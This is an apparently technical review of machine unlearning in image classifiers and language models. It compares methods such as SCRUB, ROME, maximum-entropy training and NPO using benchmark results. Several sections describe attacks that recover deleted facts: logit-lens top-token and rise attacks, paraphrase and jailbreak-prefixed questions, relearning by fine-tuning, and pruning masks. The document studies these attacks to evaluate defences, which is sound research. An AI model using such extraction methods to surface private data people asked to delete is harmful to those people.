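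Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested unlearning using classes that resemble the forgotten one. For the network without automobiles, they trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the truck logit alone, then measured the percentage of automobile test images it classified as trucks. They did the same for each unlearned network. The table gives these percentages and the averages over experiments that removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn. SCRUB pushes a network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its outputs on retained images close to them.

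| Network | Automobiles accepted as trucks | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.1 | 95.3 |
| Random labels | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| TREW | 83.6 | 95.8 |

Boundary Unlearning pushes images of the forgotten class toward the nearest wrong class, but it does worse here than random labels. This may be because it leaves these images at the border between classes, where the neighbouring class's logit is not especially high.

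Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose TREW, which removes the forgotten class from the original network's output and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then multiplies each probability by exp(β·s), where s measures that class's similarity to the forgotten one, and rescales again to get the target distribution. Without the similarity factor (β = 0), the acceptance rate was only 47.2%, so the original network's probabilities for the remaining classes are not enough to predict a retrained model's output well.

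The test favors TREW, whose target was built to reproduce the behavior the test measures. A separate attack tried to tell unlearned networks from retrained ones, with 50% accuracy being ideal. It was right 71.1% of the time for TREW, 71.9% for SCRUB, 81.1% for Boundary Unlearning and 96.8% for random labels. Random labels were among the easiest to detect, and SCRUB did about as well as TREW despite its poor result on the truck test.

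### The missing targets

Many unlearning methods, including SCRUB, raise the loss on the forget set without a target for how high it should go. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of missing targets. The right loss for each image is the one a model retrained without the forget set would have, and it varies from image to image. An unusual image may become hard to classify once it is removed from the training set, while an image with many near-duplicates in the retain set may be as easy as before. Removing some images can also raise the loss on similar ones that stay.

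Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images during unlearning with SCRUB and found that the images reached their targets at different times and many then overshot them, so no single stopping point suited them all. A uniform target keeps the loss from growing without limit, but it sets the same endpoint for every image.

Georgiev and colleagues first assumed that the retrained model's outputs were available. They fine-tuned the original network on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, minimising the squared difference between its logits and those of a retrained model. The fine-tuned network closely matched retrained models, including on images outside the fine-tuning sample. Fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas retraining from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Once the network's outputs for an image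 reached their targets, they rarely drifted away.

The remaining step is to predict those outputs without retraining for each request. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one image x from the list of training examples. To fit it, one trains many networks on random subsets of the data, records their outputs on x, and runs a sparse linear regression. This gives each training example i a weight β_i(x), its estimated effect on the output for x. The predicted output after removing the forget set F is

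h(x) = f(x) − Σ_{i∈F} β_i(x)

where f(x) is the original network's output. If the correct class leads by 6.0 in the original network, and three forgotten images have weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, the predicted lead is 4.5. Datamodel matching computes h(x) for the forget set and a sample of retained images, then fine-tunes the network toward these values.

Each image thus has its own target, which can assign high probability to one class. Using only each image's effect on itself, and ignoring the effects of training images on one another, worked for randomly chosen forget sets but much less well for sets of related images, which deletion requests are more likely to involve.

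Georgiev and colleagues evaluated datamodel matching by comparing the outputs of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained networks on each image. The method came close to full retraining on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, while earlier gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the network unchanged. Datamodel matching was least accurate on some retained images, possibly because fine-tuning undid part of the original overfitting.

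The main drawback is the computation needed to estimate the datamodels, which that comparison leaves out. For CIFAR-10, this required training between 1,000 and 40,000 networks. One set of datamodels can serve many deletion requests, but the computation is worthwhile only if there are many. An approximation that used a thousandth of the computation still worked, though less well.

### Differences below the output

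*Erased, but Not Gone*, from June 2026, looks for differences between unlearned and retrained networks in their hidden states. Its main test case is a ResNet-18 made to unlearn the airplane class of CIFAR-10. Retrained models also differ from each other, so the paper uses the variation among ten of them, trained with different random seeds, as a reference.

It compares hidden states in the penultimate layer with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of X is one network's hidden state for an image, and each row of Y is another network's hidden state for the same image, then

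CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows, so CKA measures whether two networks arrange the same images similarly relative to one another. Rotating or rescaling one network's hidden states doesn't change the score, which is 1 when the arrangements are identical.

The paper also reports results from linear probes trained on each frozen network's hidden states, using the original labels for all ten classes. The table shows each network's similarity to retrained models on airplane images and the percentage of airplanes that its probe classified correctly.

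| Network | Accuracy on airplanes (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.58 | 98.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 98.7 | 0.80 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 99.0 | 0.52 | 46.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 84.3 | 0.44 | 49.4 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 97.9 | 0.09 | 74.7 |
| SSD | 0 | 97.4 | 0.60 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 98.4 | 0.63 | 83.4 |
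| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.9 | 0.63 | 70.2 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 27.6 | 0.02 | 54.2 |

"Amnesiac" here appears to mean fine-tuning on random labels, as it does for Chundawat and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues use the name for a method that subtracts recorded training updates. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set. The POUR methods act directly on the hidden states. UNSIR damages the network with artificial noise images, then repairs it.

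SCRUB, Amnesiac, SSD and both POUR methods look successful when judged by outputs alone, but the models they produce are much less similar to retrained models than retrained models are to each other (0.80). Models produced by SCRUB, Boundary Shrink, Amnesiac and UNSIR are even less similar to retrained models than the original network was before unlearning.

The retrained model provides a baseline for the probe results. Although it had never trained on airplanes as a class, a linear layer could identify 45.1% of them from its hidden states, because features learned from other images also help to distinguish airplanes. The networks had also been pretrained on CIFAR-100, which may have supplied some of those features. Probe accuracy above chance therefore does not by itself show that a network retains what it learned about a class. The accuracies for Amnesiac (74.7%) and POUR-P (83.4%) are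 well above the baseline, however, so those networks seem to have retained much of what separates airplanes from other classes.

The two measures disagree most clearly on SCRUB. Its probe accuracy is within one point of the retrained model's, but its CKA similarity to that model is only 0.52. The two POUR methods have the highest similarity of any unlearning method, yet POUR-P also has the highest probe accuracy. The measures can disagree because the CKA values in the table use only airplane images, so they reflect how the network arranges airplanes among themselves, while the probe tests whether it separates airplanes from everything else. Low similarity shows that an unlearned network differs from a retrained one, but the difference may come from damage to the network rather than retained knowledge of airplanes. UNSIR is clearly damaged, since it lost most of its accuracy on the other classes.

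*Erased, but Not Gone* also measures the direction in which each method moves the average hidden state. For airplane images, SCRUB moved it in nearly the same direction as retraining did (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). For retained classes, the cosine similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for a retrained model outside the reference group, and in one comparison SCRUB moved the average 4.6 times as far as retraining did. SCRUB's hidden states are therefore abnormal partly because it changed those of images it was supposed to leave alone.

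The paper also argues that the remaining mismatch on airplanes lies mostly along the direction in which retraining moves them. Control tests with random directions support this strongly for the POUR methods, but not for SCRUB.

The relearning test measured how many epochs of fine-tuning on five airplane images each network needed to recognise at least 90% of airplane test images.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
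|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes faster than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on other classes. This is good evidence of leftover knowledge, although each method was run only three times. SCRUB's recovery looks the most dramatic but is hard to interpret, because its accuracy on all other classes was 0% and the network may have started to classify every image as an airplane. Amnesiac never relearned the class within the time allowed, despite its high probe accuracy.

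SCRUB's good probe result may not carry over to harder tasks, since in two harder tests it failed even at the output. It left 67.8% accuracy on the forgotten class in a larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, and 26.5% in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

Two other papers test the incompetent teacher, which *Erased, but Not Gone* doesn't. *RULER* (2026) adapted the method to networks that classify rows of tabular data. The unlearned networks passed the paper's output tests, but when 1% of the records were deleted, the hidden states of the forgotten records were further from those of the retained records than with four other methods. A flat target can thus make deleted examples stand out inside the network as well as at the output.

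*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) removed ten image classes, one at a time, with the incompetent-teacher method. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0% in eight cases and to 16% and 18% in the other two. One relearning method then raised accuracy to 70–98%, though a network that had never seen the class might also have learned to recognize it to some extent quickly.

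## Maximising entropy at every layer to delete a fact

Training an image classifier toward a flat output can leave the forgotten class readable in its hidden states. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to prevent this in language models by flattening the intermediate layers as well as the output. They deleted one fact at a time, mainly from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model from 2021.

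### The logit lens

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running hidden state. The model normally computes logits only from the final state, by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix W with one row per token. Since all the layers write to the same running state, this operation also gives meaningful results earlier on. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the hidden state h_ℓ of any layer ℓ:

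D_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

The result is a distribution over the whole vocabulary that roughly shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. In edited models, Patil and colleagues often found the deleted answer among the top tokens in the middle layers but not at the output.

They designed two attacks that use this. The top-token attack collects the four most probable tokens at each of layers 17 to 21. At each of ten layers, the rise attack collects the two tokens whose probability increases most from one layer to the next. A third attack needs no access to hidden states. A paraphrasing model rewords the question in four ways, and the attacker samples five answers to each version.

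Each attack produces up to 20 candidate answers, and a fact counts as not deleted if the right answer is among them. The reasoning is that an attacker may be able to try 20 passwords or send harassing emails to 20 possible addresses. A person who asked a company to delete their address would also hardly be satisfied if a model still listed it among 20 candidates.

This criterion lacks a baseline, however. A model that never learned someone's native language could easily include the right one among 20 guesses. Patil and colleagues did not run the attacks on a model trained without the facts, so we don't know whether a very low recovery rate is closer to that model's rate than a moderate one.

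### Editing one fact

The main editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single weight matrix M in layer 6 of GPT-J, treating it as a memory that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps. ROME takes the input to M at the last token of the subject's name as the key k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model produce the desired output, and adds a matrix Δ to M so that (M + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

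The update has rank one, so it is the product of a column vector a and a row vector bᵀ, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) sets out. For any key k, the output of the edited matrix is

(M + abᵀ)k = Mk + (bᵀk)a

The edit always pushes in the same direction, a, and its strength depends on how well the key aligns with b. Rewording the question can change the key, or the context that later layers combine with the edit, so the edit may not fully transfer to the new wording. MEMIT, the other method, spreads its update over layers 5 to 7.

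### The targets

Both methods can optimise any objective. Patil and colleagues compared several:

- **Empty response:** raise the probability of the word "dummy". This worked better than "I don't know".
- **Lower probability:** reduce the probability of the right answer, without naming a replacement.
- **Wrong answer:** raise the probability of one specific false answer.
- **Head projection:** push the right answer out of the top k tokens, both at the output and in the logit-lens distributions of chosen layers.
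- **Maximum entropy:** flatten those same distributions.

The last objective is to maximise

(1/|L|) Σ_{ℓ∈L} H(D_ℓ)

where L is the set of chosen layers. The target at each layer is therefore uniform over GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,400 tokens, with an entropy of 10.8 nats. For GPT-J, L contained layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28. That covers every layer that the two lens attacks read, but not layers 10 to 15.

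### Recovery rates

The facts came from CounterFact, a set of factual sentences to complete, and zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. The table gives the percentage of deleted facts that each attack recovered.

| Target | CounterFact, ROME: top-token | CounterFact, ROME: rise | CounterFact, ROME: rewording | CounterFact, MEMIT: top-token | zsRE, ROME: top-token |
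|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 98.6 | 20.7 |
| Empty response | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Lower probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 41.4 |
| Head projection | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 31.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 34.2 | 2.9 |

Patil and colleagues tried to maximise entropy by constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME, but the answer's probability did not fall at all and accuracy on other facts did not change. The results therefore serve as a rough baseline for the unedited model. The top-token attack recovered 99.3% of the CounterFact facts, and rewording recovered 75.8%. Against this baseline, training on a wrong answer left the facts about as readable in the middle layers as no edit at all.

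The 99.2% is an extreme case. Editing the model to give a wrong answer worked much better on zsRE, and on the newer Llama-2 model the figure for CounterFact was 64.9%, against 3.1% for maximum entropy. With ROME, the wrong-answer method also gave the lowest recovery from reworded questions on both datasets. The wrong answer only has to be the most likely output, so the method can work against people who question the model while doing little against those who inspect its layers.

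The top-token attack uses only the ranking of tokens, so flattening the distribution would not defeat it if the answer stayed on top. The 1.7% success rate shows that maximising entropy usually pushed the answer out of the top four. That rate is still well above the 0.04% expected from 20 random tokens, but the attack would probably succeed more often on a model that had never learned the facts, because that model's top tokens would be plausible answers.

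With MEMIT, maximum entropy was only five points better than lowering the answer's probability, and head projection beat both. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to attack. But the MEMIT edits also lowered accuracy on related facts by less than the ROME edits did (3.3 points compared with 6.3), so the difference may reflect the strength of the edit.

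### The limits of training against the lens

Maximum entropy gave almost no extra protection against rewording. Reworded questions recovered 27.9% of the CounterFact facts with ROME, about as many as with an empty response, and 50.8% with MEMIT. The edit flattened the token distributions at each layer for one wording of the question, and other wordings could still lead to the answer.

Patil and colleagues tried adding five paraphrases per fact to the training objective, using the lower-probability target. This protected against those exact paraphrases, but new ones still recovered 29.3% of the facts. More aggressive editing reduced that share but also lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 points.

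They present the rise attack as a test against a method the defence was not designed for. Maximum entropy did well on it in GPT-J, but the attack uses the same lens, on layers that the objective had already flattened. Even so, the protection failed in GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, where the top-token attack recovered 6.3% of the facts and the rise attack 41.4%. (The head-projection results for that model have exactly the same two figures, so one of the rows may be an error.)

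*Steering off Course* (2025) notes that the lens can detect only what is linearly decodable through the output matrix. It may therefore miss knowledge that later layers would still have to transform into a token.

ROME also leaves nearly all of the network's weights unchanged, so the original fact may survive in them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tested this for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, using a single learned mask that prunes part of the network. The mask brought back the original fact in about 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Those edits replaced one fact with another. An entropy edit might be harder to reverse, but its weight update has the same form.

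### Later tests of layer-wise entropy

Most recent entropy methods, including that of Xu and colleagues, act only on the final output. Two later papers retested the layer-wise version as a baseline, but its results were much less consistent than in 2023.

In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) used entropy training to remove many memorised strings at once, such as 50 email addresses. Their own method, also called REVS, edits individual neurons to lower the rank of the tokens in a string. They attacked every layer with the logit lens, taking the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens at each. In the table, a resistance score of 100 means the attack never found the complete target, and 0 means the target was fully exposed. The last column gives the percentage of other memorised strings that the model could still reproduce after entropy training.

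| Model and strings | Resistance: maximum entropy | Resistance: head projection | Resistance: REVS | Other strings kept after maximum entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 69.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 32.9 | 26.3 | 78.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, invented social security numbers | 5.2 | 3.1 | 98.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-J, email addresses | 35.0 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 57.9 |
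| GPT-J, invented social security numbers | 32.9 | 80.2 | 99.1 | 27.7 |

Maximum entropy resisted the attack better than any other method on Llama-3's email addresses, but it destroyed about four fifths of the addresses the model was supposed to keep. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, so the damage would not have been visible from those tests. The attack is harsher than the 20-candidate one, and the settings for web addresses were carried over from email addresses, but neither fact explains why maximum entropy did so much worse than head projection on GPT-J.

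Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. With 20 candidates, the top-token attack recovered 42.3% of answers after training on a wrong answer, 30.0% after lowering the answer's probability, 18.5% after maximising entropy and 3.6% after head projection. Maximising entropy again worked better than training on a single wrong answer, but it was no longer the best defence. The hardest rewordings, which put a jailbreak prompt before the question, recovered 40.2% of answers after maximising entropy and 10.1% after head projection.

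The entropy edit was weaker than head projection in this experiment, removing 88% of the answer's probability instead of 99.9%. Yet it cut accuracy on similar images by 12 points, compared with 0.7 for head projection. A stronger entropy edit would probably have hidden the answers better but done even more harm. Head projection only has to lower one token's rank, whereas maximum entropy changes the entire distribution.

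### Hiding from a lens, or removing the answer

A low score on a lens might mean that training removed the knowledge, or only that it moved it to where the lens doesn't detect it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* with the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by an estimate of the later layers' average effect before applying the output matrix. They chose it because unlearning can shift hidden states in ways that make the ordinary logit lens unreliable.

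Researchers added a term to an unlearning objective that penalised what could be read with the lens, then fine-tuned the resulting models on some of the forgotten facts. The strongest penalty reduced the lens score from 0.67 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is one trained without the facts. But it raised recovery of other forgotten facts after fine-tuning from 0.283 to 0.387.

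An independent measure barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) introduced this measure, which copies the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the answer from them. The penalty targets specific tokens instead of maximising entropy, and each setting had only three training runs. Still, this is the most direct evidence that training against a lens can improve the lens score without removing the knowledge.

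Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, still train with the logit lens, but they choose the layer separately for each input. They first compared a Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors with one trained without some of those authors. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens for the missing authors, many of which are presumably ordinary words. When they copied in a single hidden state from the first model, the second model predicted all the tokens. That hidden state therefore already contained the complete answer, and the layer at which this happened varied widely between inputs.

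TULIP finds the first layer from which the logit lens keeps ranking the answer token first. It then trains the hidden state at that layer to be orthogonal to the token's row in W by minimising the squared cosine between them. Because the loss is computed at that layer, it does not update the later layers for that input. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that depth matters. Interventions at layers 9 and 16 cut recall of the targeted facts to about 1.5% in English, while one at layer 30 left it almost unchanged.

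Unlike maximum entropy, TULIP doesn't push the probabilities of the other tokens toward uniform. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the unlearned model gave the same wrong name as the model trained without that author. Its answers were also statistically hard to distinguish from that model's, with a p-value of 0.89 for the original questions and 0.81 for reworded ones. The p-value fell to 0.30 when Kim and colleagues stored the weights at 4-bit precision, so the edit may be fragile. They did not test the fine-tuning attack that exposed the weakness of the Jacobian-lens penalty.

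## Maximum-entropy unlearning in language models

Model editing removes facts one at a time. To delete everything a model knows about twenty people, researchers usually fine-tune it on a whole forget set. The main alternative to maximising entropy in this setting is gradient ascent.

### What gradient ascent leaves open

Gradient ascent minimises log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right token. This loss falls toward −∞ as p_y approaches zero. Its gradient is 1 − p_y on the right token's logit and −p_k on the logit of every other token k. When p_y is 0.97, the gradient on the right token's logit is only 0.03. Once p_y is near zero, that gradient stays close to 1, so training keeps changing the weights long after the right token has become very unlikely.

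Each gradient ascent step raises the logits of tokens other than the target in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. Suppose a model gives "film" 90%, "movie" 8% and all other tokens together 2%. If "film" were removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 100%, "movie" would have 80%, and gradient ascent pushes it higher still. The model would then be nearly as confident as before and give the same answer in a different word. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, cite this shift to a synonym as a basic flaw of losses that only suppress the correct token.

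Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular variant from 2024, fixes the missing lower bound. Its loss can be written as

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r), with r = (p / p_ref)^β

where p is the probability of the whole answer and p_ref is its probability before unlearning. The loss approaches zero as p does. Compared with gradient ascent, the push is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong, which starts at 1 and fades. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.40 after the answer has become a million times less likely. It drops to 0.002 after a fall by a factor of 10³⁰, which a 30-token answer reaches when each token becomes ten times less likely. NPO therefore stops eventually, but it doesn't specify where the probability should go either.

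### The ME+GD loss

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, specify the whole distribution. They join each question in the forget set to its answer, giving a sequence of T tokens, and minimise

L_ME = (1/T) Σ_t KL(P_t‖u) = log K − (1/T) Σ_t H(P_t)

where P_t is the model's prediction at position t and u is uniform over the vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the entropy cannot exceed log 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats and the loss always lies between 0 and 10.4. The full method, ME+GD, minimises α·L_ME plus the ordinary training loss on the retain set (GD stands for gradient descent). The weight α ranged from 0.1 to 1 in their experiments.

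They justify the uniform target by comparing it to a model with random weights. Such a model has seen no data, so it can't leak any, and its behavior is easy to define because it guesses at random. Chundawat and colleagues similarly used an untrained teacher for image classifiers. But a language model with random weights doesn't know English either. Xu and colleagues found that a model that lacked a fact had an entropy of only about 4 nats where the fact belonged.

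Most unlearning methods compute the forget loss only on the answer. Yuan and colleagues also compute it on the question, and when they left the question out, performance on the retain set became less stable.

The gradient of this entropy loss vanishes when the model is nearly certain of its prediction, and one of their examples may show the effect. After one epoch of training, the model still recited a memorised answer word for word, and after the second it produced gibberish. The learning rate was still rising during the first epoch, which may also have contributed to the slow start.

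### Results on invented authors

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers produce a retrained comparison model with little compute. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, who were absent from existing models' training data. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all 200 authors and a second copy, which serves as the retrained model, on only the retained authors. The standard tasks are to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

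Yuan and colleagues measure utility as the harmonic mean of six scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts, which is close to zero if any one score is. Their forgetting score is one minus the average of five scores on the deleted authors, such as word overlap with the true answer and the probability of that answer. Each table cell gives utility and then forgetting, and higher is better for both. IDK stands for "I don't know".

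| Method | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GA+GD) | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |
| NPO+GD | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| ME+GD | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| IDK+GD | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

ME+GD is clearly the best of these methods at keeping both utility and forgetting high. But the forgetting score favors it, because any output that differs from the true answer raises the score, whether or not it is readable. After deleting 10% of the authors, ME+GD's random characters had a word overlap of 0.04 with the true answers, compared with 0.41 for the retrained model's answers. ME+GD therefore scored better on that component than a model that never saw those authors.

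The output also did not become uniform. After the 10% deletion, the average probability of the true answer's tokens was 0.98%, about 300 times the uniform value of 1/32,000. A few high-probability tokens could account for most of that average.

Yuan and colleagues then simulated a series of deletion requests. ME+GD kept its utility even after nine rounds that removed 90% of the authors. NPO's utility fell to almost zero within a few rounds of 1% each, although it had survived single deletions of 5% and 10%. The cause seems to be that each round uses the previous round's output as its reference model. Using the original model as the reference in every round stabilised NPO, presumably because it reduced the further training pressure on answers that earlier rounds had already made less likely. But this requires keeping a copy of the model that still contains the deleted data.

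### Results on real people

In a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn facts about 20 real people it could already answer questions about. They used 20 other people as the retain set and measured utility on another 20. They also tested the model's general abilities on benchmarks including TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting | TriviaQA (%) |
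|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1 |
| GA+GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7.4 |
| NPO+GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 48.5 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 33.6 |

The utility gap between GA+GD and ME+GD comes mostly from one component, the probability of the reference answers, which was 0.06 for GA+GD and 0.21 for ME+GD. The harmonic mean magnifies this difference, so the gap overstates how much the methods differ. The share of replies that implied the right answer was almost the same, at 48% for GA+GD and 49% for ME+GD. The TriviaQA scores are better evidence that gradient ascent did wider damage.

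When Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA weights instead of the whole network, the utility of GA+GD rose to 0.41, compared with 0.46 for ME+GD. Fine-tuning on the retain set with no forget loss gave 0.48, so the entropy term reduced utility by only 0.02. The two methods still differed widely on TriviaQA, where GA+GD scored 11.5% and ME+GD scored 43.6%.

### Training on "I don't know"

A more user-friendly approach trains the model to refuse. The IDK method pairs each question in the forget set with one of 100 refusals, such as "I don't know." The TOFU results show that combining this method with ordinary training on the retain set (IDK+GD) can make the model refuse almost everything.

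The retained answers were still present in those models. After the 5% deletion, their tokens had an average probability of 0.74, although the model's actual replies had a word overlap of only 0.01 with them. Both figures are possible because each token's probability is calculated given the correct earlier words. A refusal only has to be more probable at the first token, and the rest of the true answer can stay as predictable as before.

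Yuan and colleagues therefore add an answer preservation (AP) loss on retained questions:

L_AP = (1/β) log(1 + (p(refusal) / p(answer))^β)

The AP loss lowers the probability of a refusal and raises that of the right answer, and its effect is stronger when refusals are more likely. IDK+AP kept utility at about 0.75 in all three TOFU tasks. Its utility fell to almost zero by the end of the series of 10% deletions, when little retained data was left, but adding unrelated instruction data mostly prevented this.

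The same mechanism limits how much IDK+AP forgets. After the 10% deletion, the tokens of the deleted answers still had an average probability of 0.70 under IDK+AP, compared with 0.01 under ME+GD. The IDK+AP model refuses to answer but still has the answer largely intact, so anyone who could make its reply start with the right words would probably get the rest. ME+GD at least disrupts the prediction of every token. A later section discusses whether the facts come back after further training.

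### Gibberish or a plausible guess?

The retrained TOFU model often makes up answers to questions about the deleted authors, who were not in its training data. For example, it said that one author's father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist, but in the benchmark the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o classify all of the model's answers about the deleted authors, and it labeled 74% as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts.

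They take this as a reason not to imitate the retrained model. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may find the model making false statements about them, and may have to reveal the truth to correct them. The person also can't tell whether the errors come from unlearning or from ordinary hallucination. This is a good argument about what a product should do, but it doesn't show that gibberish is a better sign of ignorance, since Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts that a calibrated model will hallucinate when it lacks the facts.

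Gibberish also shows readers what was deleted, which is the Streisand effect again. When asked for book titles by one deleted author, the ME+GD model printed a single Cyrillic letter over and over.

TOFU's test supports this. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded right answer. It then compares the ratios of the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality, is low if the two sets of ratios clearly differ. During ME+GD training, it was 2 × 10⁻¹³ after the first epoch, 0.29 after the second and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ after the fifth. On this measure, the model resembled the retrained one after the second epoch, then moved away from it as it continued toward the uniform distribution.

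Yuan and colleagues conclude instead that forget quality is unreliable, since the text was already gibberish after the second epoch. They add that NPO reached a forget quality of 0.92 when 27.5% of its outputs still implied the true answer. They are right that the test doesn't measure the generated text, but the NPO result may not be a failure. The word overlap between NPO's outputs and the true answers was 0.42, about the same as the retrained model's 0.41 on what seems to have been a larger forget set. GPT-4o called 74% of the retrained model's answers hallucinations, and the other 26% presumably included some correct guesses. We can't tell whether 27.5% is too high without knowing how often the retrained model's outputs also implied the true answer.

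When a model is asked for a real person's private details, a refusal seems preferable to a false claim or a string of symbols. But a guess that matches the retrained model's guesses is better evidence of what the model knows than either, which is the argument for using reference distributions.

### Flattening fewer tokens

Several refinements keep the idea of raising entropy but apply it more narrowly. Zhai and colleagues restrict it to part of the vocabulary and part of the answer. Their method, PALU, first has a language model mark the words that carry sensitive information. At the first three tokens of each marked span, it takes the 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest and minimises

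(1/5,000) Σ_i (z_i − c)²

where c is the average of all the model's current logits. At unmarked tokens, a KL term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. The remaining marked tokens get no loss at all, on the reasoning that the model can't continue a sensitive phrase it never starts.

Flattening only the most probable token destroyed the model's utility, while flattening the top 5,000 worked about as well as flattening the whole vocabulary. Setting c to match a uniform distribution did worse than using the average logit, and Zhai and colleagues call the uniform target too strict. Their own target would also produce odd text if training reached it, because the 5,000 most probable tokens would all have the average logit, and every other token with an above-average logit would become more probable than them. The fluency scores below suggest that training stops well before that point.

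The table shows results on TOFU with 5% of the authors deleted, listing Llama-2-7B first and Llama-3.1-8B second. PDU, the method from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, has a loss that is zero only when all logits are equal.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| PDU | 0.002 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.81 |
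| PALU | 0.71 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.87 |

PALU's advantage in utility is believable. Its advantage in forget quality means less, because the test found no clear difference in either case, and a p-value of 0.71 is not stronger evidence of a match than 0.63.

ME+GD balances forgetting and retaining with a fixed weight α, chosen in advance. PDU instead limits the retain loss and minimises the forget loss subject to that limit. During training, a multiplier on the retain loss rises while that loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. In this comparison, flattening the whole vocabulary worked far worse on Llama 2 than on Llama 3.1. A competitor ran these experiments, though, and PDU's developers might have tuned their method better.

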